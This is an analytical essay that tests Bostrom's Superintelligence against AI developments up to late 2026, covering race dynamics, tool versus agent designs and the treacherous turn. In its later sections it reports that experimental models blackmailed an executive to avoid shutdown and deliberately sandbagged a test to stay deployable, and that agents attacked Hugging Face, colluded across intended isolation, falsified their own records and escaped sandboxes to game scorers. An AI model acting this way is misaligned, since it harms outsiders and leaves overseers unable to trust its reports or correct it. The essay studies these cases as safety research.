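In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

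Rivals passed that level before the end of the year. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result overstates what they could do against a real company. The result is still well beyond what Mythos Preview showed in April, but it does not show who was ahead in December, because Anthropic had newer models too.

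A seven-month lead over every rival would have decided the outcome of Bostrom's one-year takeoff. But Anthropic's lead was in one kind of ability, and Epoch measured it against a trend rather than the next-best company. Anthropic used the time to help defenders. By June it was selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In 2014, Grace had asked whether a successful project would sell its technology or hoard it in the hope of taking over the world. Scaling gives developers a strong reason to sell, since they have to pay for the next model.

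### Could a lead still widen?

Public releases may make the gap between developers look smaller than it is. If a developer uses its best models only internally, outsiders can't easily tell how far ahead it is. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). But OpenAI was not the only developer with such a model. On 5 October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had published a major result in theoretical computer science, with a proof that came from an internal Anthropic model.

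Automated research is a stronger reason to expect wider gaps. Suppose a developer is six months ahead when its models triple the speed of its research, and it keeps those models to itself. Over the next six months it makes eighteen months of progress at the old pace, while its rival makes six. When the rival reaches the same speed, it is still six months behind by the calendar, but the gap has grown from six months of old-pace progress to eighteen.

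*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project could gain a decisive lead even if progress is gradual, contrary to the view that trade, theft and coalitions against the leader would keep projects level. The example supports this argument if secrets don't leak and computing power doesn't hold the leader back. AI's growing share of AI research makes the argument more plausible than it was in 2019, but the gaps between public models have not yet grown as we would expect if it were right. Bostrom's claim about a decisive lead can't be tested yet, because it concerns what happens once a takeoff is under way.

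### Racing and pausing

Small gaps between projects make it harder for one to dominate, but they also make a race more dangerous. Bostrom described a simple model in which safety precautions slow a team down and the fastest team builds the first superintelligence. If all the teams are equally capable, the least careful one wins, so each ends up taking no precautions. The risk rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another's capability. In 2026 several developers have similar ability and publish scores on the same tests. However, the model leaves out customers and courts, which give companies some reason to be careful, and the developers do spend money on safety.

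One remedy in the book was for competitors to invest in each other, so that the losers would still share in the gains. Brundage complained that Bostrom had not explained how to get competing companies to do this. A decade later, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposed something similar. One or more companies with shareholders from many countries would develop human-level AI. These companies would have stronger corporate governance and face less risk of being seized by a government, and a government would set rules for responsible development. States could add international agreements where feasible. Bostrom called this "basically the status quo" and said his conviction in it was not very high.

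Under this plan, foreigners who owned shares would have less to fear from an American winner. The plan would do less to slow development, because shareholders in the leading company would often want it to stay ahead.

By 2026 Bostrom also worried that a leader could not pause without losing the lead to a less cautious rival. In the book he had imagined a leader using a six-month head start to work on safety. If its researchers were emulations running 100,000 times as fast as people, they would have 50,000 years of thinking time, while a company with human researchers gets only six months from the same lead. On his website Bostrom now writes that we could have used the years since the book to prepare, but "mostly spent the time on the couch munching potato chips".

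In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander questions how much winning matters. If AI is an ordinary technology, like electricity or stealth bombers, those who fall behind can copy it and catch up. If it isn't, he thinks the winner has to worry about controlling it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to states. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, racing for it risks war between great powers and loss of control over the system. They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and each races only because it fears that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Agreement in a trust dilemma depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing, and large data centres are much easier to find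 than the personal computers Bostrom had in mind.

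## Oracles, tools and agents: what the book expected about control

A developer that wins the race to superintelligence still has to control it. Bostrom sorted the methods for doing so into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by "boxing" it so that it can affect the world only through one narrow channel. Motivation selection shapes what the system tries to do. One form, which he called domesticity, gives the system a final goal of having little effect on the world beyond its task. Which methods a developer can use depends on the type of system.

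| Type | What it does | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Developers can box it and give it modest goals | Its operator gains great power, and its answers could manipulate people |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits | It could show a preview, or work in stages | It is hard to box, and may follow the words of a command instead of the intention |
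| Sovereign | Acts on its own towards broad goals | It could resist misuse by its operator | Nobody can box it, and its goals have to be right first time |
| Tool | Runs without goals of its own | It seems as harmless as ordinary software | A powerful search for solutions can produce dangerous plans |

Oracles look safest on this list, and Bostrom suggested ways to make them safer. Developers could reset an oracle after every question, so that it gains nothing by steering people towards easy ones. They could run several slightly different oracles that cannot communicate, and accept only the answers on which all of them agree. They could also stick to questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as requests for mathematical proofs. Mathematicians now use AI this way. A model writes a proof and a program such as Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model.

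Bostrom still declined to say which type is safest. Whoever operates an oracle might abuse it, while developers could design a sovereign to favour nobody. He had little faith in a genie's stop button, because a genie whose final goal is to complete the current command will ignore the next one. He also pointed out that one type can stand in for another. For example, an oracle can give step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done, or write the code for a genie.

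### Karnofsky's tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about AI had overlooked the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but does not try to maximise any goal. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

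*Tools versus agents* gives his definitions. Both kinds of system calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. If somebody asks for a way to prevent human suffering, either system might find that killing everyone would work, but with a tool, a person reads that plan and rejects it.

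Bostrom replied that ordinary software is a poor model for a safe superintelligence. Ordinary software often fails to do what its programmers intended, and we survive because it is too weak for the failures to matter much. More advanced AI also works differently, because the programmer writes a test for success and leaves the machine to search for something that passes. The machine may find a plan that passes in a way nobody wanted, and a user who doesn't notice the flaw will carry out the plan themselves.

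The search itself could also become dangerous, by leading the tool to act as an agent even though nobody designed it as one. A sophisticated search has to plan its own work, including where to look and how to use its computing power. If it is capable enough, the best plan it finds might begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it.

Bostrom gave a small, real example of a search with a surprising result. Researchers used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor that engineers thought it needed. The resulting circuit looked as if it should not work, but its board was acting as a makeshift radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers.

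Bostrom concluded that it might be better to build agents on purpose and store their values separately from their beliefs, so that people would know where to look for the values. Some readers in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, the reading-group discussion of this chapter, were not convinced. One said that he could pause a conventional problem-solving program and predict exactly what it would do next, and that only opaque methods such as neural networks were likely to produce hidden agents. Another thought the important feature of a tool was that it does nothing until somebody asks. Both points are reasonable, but developers later built general AI from neural networks and then made it act with less and less prompting.

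### From ChatGPT to agents

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, fitted Karnofsky's picture better than Bostrom's. For a while, people had a fairly general AI that was hardly an agent. It could write plans, code and advice on almost any subject, but after answering it did nothing until the user sent another message.

Turning the model into an agent took little extra software. A program runs the model's output as a command on a computer, returns the result to the model as text, and repeats this until the task is finished. The same model can therefore answer questions in a chat window or carry out commands on a computer, much as Bostrom had said one type of system could stand in for another. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days. OpenAI's personal agents,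 called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things without waiting for a specific request, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026).

Bostrom was right to doubt that tools would be a lasting safeguard, but his reason has held up less well. He warned that agency might emerge by accident inside a powerful search, but companies built agents deliberately, because customers will pay more for finished work than for advice. Katja Grace had suggested something like this in the reading group, writing that if people are slow and scarce compared with AI, there may be strong pressure to take them out of decisions altogether. Gwern made the economic case at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The agents companies built also lack the feature that made Bostrom prefer agents, since a language model has no separate place where anyone can read its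 values.

The Quillette essay treats ChatGPT as Bostrom's oracle and OpenAI's Custom GPTs, chatbots from November 2023 that could act through other software, as his genies. It calls these "key milestones" that OpenAI has passed. The labels fit how people use the products, but Bostrom used "oracle" for a system that was superintelligent in every domain, unless he said otherwise. In his looser sense, a pocket calculator is already a narrow oracle, so reaching that stage means little. The essay also lists the four types as paths to superintelligence, whereas Bostrom was comparing designs for a superintelligence that somebody already knew how to build.

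The personal agents of 2026 fall between genies and sovereigns. They can act on standing instructions, but their goals are modest and their users can switch them off. Developers have mostly given up the precaution that made oracles attractive. By May 2023, paying users could let ChatGPT browse the web.

### Getting a machine to want the right thing

A system that acts for people needs a goal that is safe to act on. Bostrom imagined an AI with the final goal of making its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only through useful work, such as giving good answers and making money. Once it is capable enough, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, because that achieves the goal more fully and reliably. He called this a perverse instantiation, an outcome that satisfies the goal as written but not as intended.

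Adding exceptions to a goal doesn't help much. An AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If its makers forbid it to interfere with the facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom thought it might be impossible to write a complete set of rules or values directly. Laws have gaps too, but judges and juries use common sense to ignore absurd readings. He saw more promise in indirect methods, such as giving an AI the goal of achieving what we would have wanted if we had thought long and hard.

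Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had made part of this problem look easier. He was criticising Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose arguments were similar to Bostrom's. He separated two tasks: producing a function that tells good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person does, and getting an AI to care about that function. GPT-4 usually did what people intended and gave sensible answers to moral questions, so a program could use a later version as the function by asking it to judge outcomes. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI never to understand them.

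Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping its preferences. Another critic said that consulting GPT-4 was like phoning a stranger to ask what is good, and that it brought nobody closer to controlling a superintelligence. A commenter answered that the stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, while developers can build a language model into the system that makes the decision. Others asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences rather than, in some sense, having them, and no one in the discussion had a test that would settle this.

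Bostrom's text gives each side some support because it describes two difficulties that arise at different times. He is explicit about the later one. He imagines someone objecting that a superintelligence must know we did not want this, and answers that it "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". But in his example its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what its programmers meant. It might use its understanding to pretend to share their aims until they could no longer stop it. It is therefore a misreading to say that Bostrom expected a superintelligence to misunderstand us.

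The earlier difficulty is that the seed AI's makers have to give it a goal while it is still fairly simple. Bostrom called representing happiness inside such a machine "itself a difficult problem". Here Barnett's argument does count against him. Language models learned a usable concept of happiness from text well before superintelligence, and developers can now describe a goal in ordinary words to a system that already understands them. That removes one reason for pessimism. The larger part of Bostrom's argument is about whether a superintelligence would care what we meant, which can't be tested yet.

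### Why passing a test may prove little

Bostrom introduced the treacherous turn with a story about driverless vehicles and military drones. Early versions crash or kill civilians, later ones do so less often, and the public concludes from good data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable system in a sealed environment, see it behave well, and release it. That conclusion misleads them, because a sufficiently capable system with bad goals would also behave well in the test to be released.

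Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system has hostile goals, and that a friendly system passes a safety test 99% of the time. If a hostile system can't recognise the test and passes only 20% of the time, a pass cuts the chance of hostility to about 2%. If a hostile system recognises the test and also passes 99% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 10%, and running more tests of the same kind won't change that.

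Some treacherous turns would involve no deceit at first. The AI built to make its sponsor happy has no hidden plan until it discovers that it could do this by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain, so an earlier inspection would find nothing wrong. Bostrom also thought an AI might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to hide its progress, and might change how it reasons if it suspected people were reading its thoughts.

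Researchers have since seen parts of this in experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider before acting whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it said it was a test. The researchers did not control which answer the model gave, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

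This was not a treacherous turn, because the model was responding to a threat, did not wait until it was strong, and wrote out its reasons where the researchers could read them. But the result suggests that a safety test can make a model look much better than it is if the model recognises the test.

Bronson Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on purpose. In one test, OpenAI's model o3 read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50% on a set of chemistry questions, and it planned to get enough of them wrong to stay below that score. The researchers then trained o3 to reason about written rules against such behaviour. Across 26 evaluations, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. They found that models acted covertly less often when they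 thought they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from o3 recognising tests.

Bostrom's remark about failing tests on purpose anticipated the chemistry result quite closely. But the model kept its score down within one short task, and the experiment gave no sign that it was waiting for a chance to take power, which was the rest of the plan Bostrom described.

### The Hugging Face break-in

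In the most serious incident so far, in July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated on a cybersecurity benchmark spent several days carrying out a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack.

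Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. The agents recognised that their actions were out of bounds and unethical. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. At least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

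This looks more like a treacherous turn than either experiment does, because it combined deception with a real attack on outsiders, but it still falls well short of one. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win. These agents attacked while people could still stop them, and they did so in pursuit of a test score. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering with records was always to fool the automated scorer, never to fool people. They also showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning.

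Another of Bostrom's examples fits better. He predicted that an AI built to maximise a reward signal would eventually take control of the signal instead of earning the reward. He described this happening once the AI had a decisive strategic advantage, but the agents of July 2026 tried to manipulate their scorer without one. The incident also resembles the dangerous search in his reply to Karnofsky, but these systems were already agents, so it isn't evidence that a tool would turn into one.

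There have been many smaller warnings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from sealed environments to cheat on tasks. Bostrom's treacherous turn comes "without warning", so these incidents are some comfort, since they may be evidence that bad goals will become visible early, while people can still correct them. But people catch the systems that hide their behaviour badly, and later systems may hide it better. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Nobody can yet test the treacherous turn itself, because no AI has been strong enough to make human opposition useless.

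### Can a program have goals?

The Quillette essay rejects much of this, arguing that programs have only the goals people put into them and that nothing in the code corresponds to desire or intent. It cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned decades ago that naming a piece of code "GOAL" or "UNDERSTAND" does not show that the program has a goal or understands anything.

Bostrom's argument requires much less than desire. He wrote that for an agent to have motivations, these may need to be "functionally integrated" with the way it makes decisions. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In this sense, a system has a goal if some outcome reliably governs which plans it chooses, whether or not it feels anything. The essay partly accepts this when it allows that a "zombie" superintelligence could, in theory, wipe out humanity.

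A definition this broad could count everything as having goals. In the reading group's discussion of tools, one participant suggested that even a nuclear explosion could probably be described as having a goal. Another replied that what matters is adaptive planning, which a bomb doesn't do, because it explodes in the same way whatever people do to prevent the damage.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face planned adaptively. When they could not get a passing score in the intended way, they tried other ways, divided up the work and pursued whatever seemed promising. Nobody had told them to attack another company. McDermott's warning doesn't apply here, because the evidence for a goal is how the agents behaved, not what a programmer called part of the code.

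The essay is right that the goal came from people, since OpenAI had set the test. Bostrom would agree, because in most of his examples things go wrong when the machine pursues exactly the goal its makers gave it. The essay also asks how a machine without feelings could make creative discoveries. The mathematical results of October 2026 answer that question, unless the models that produced them have feelings.
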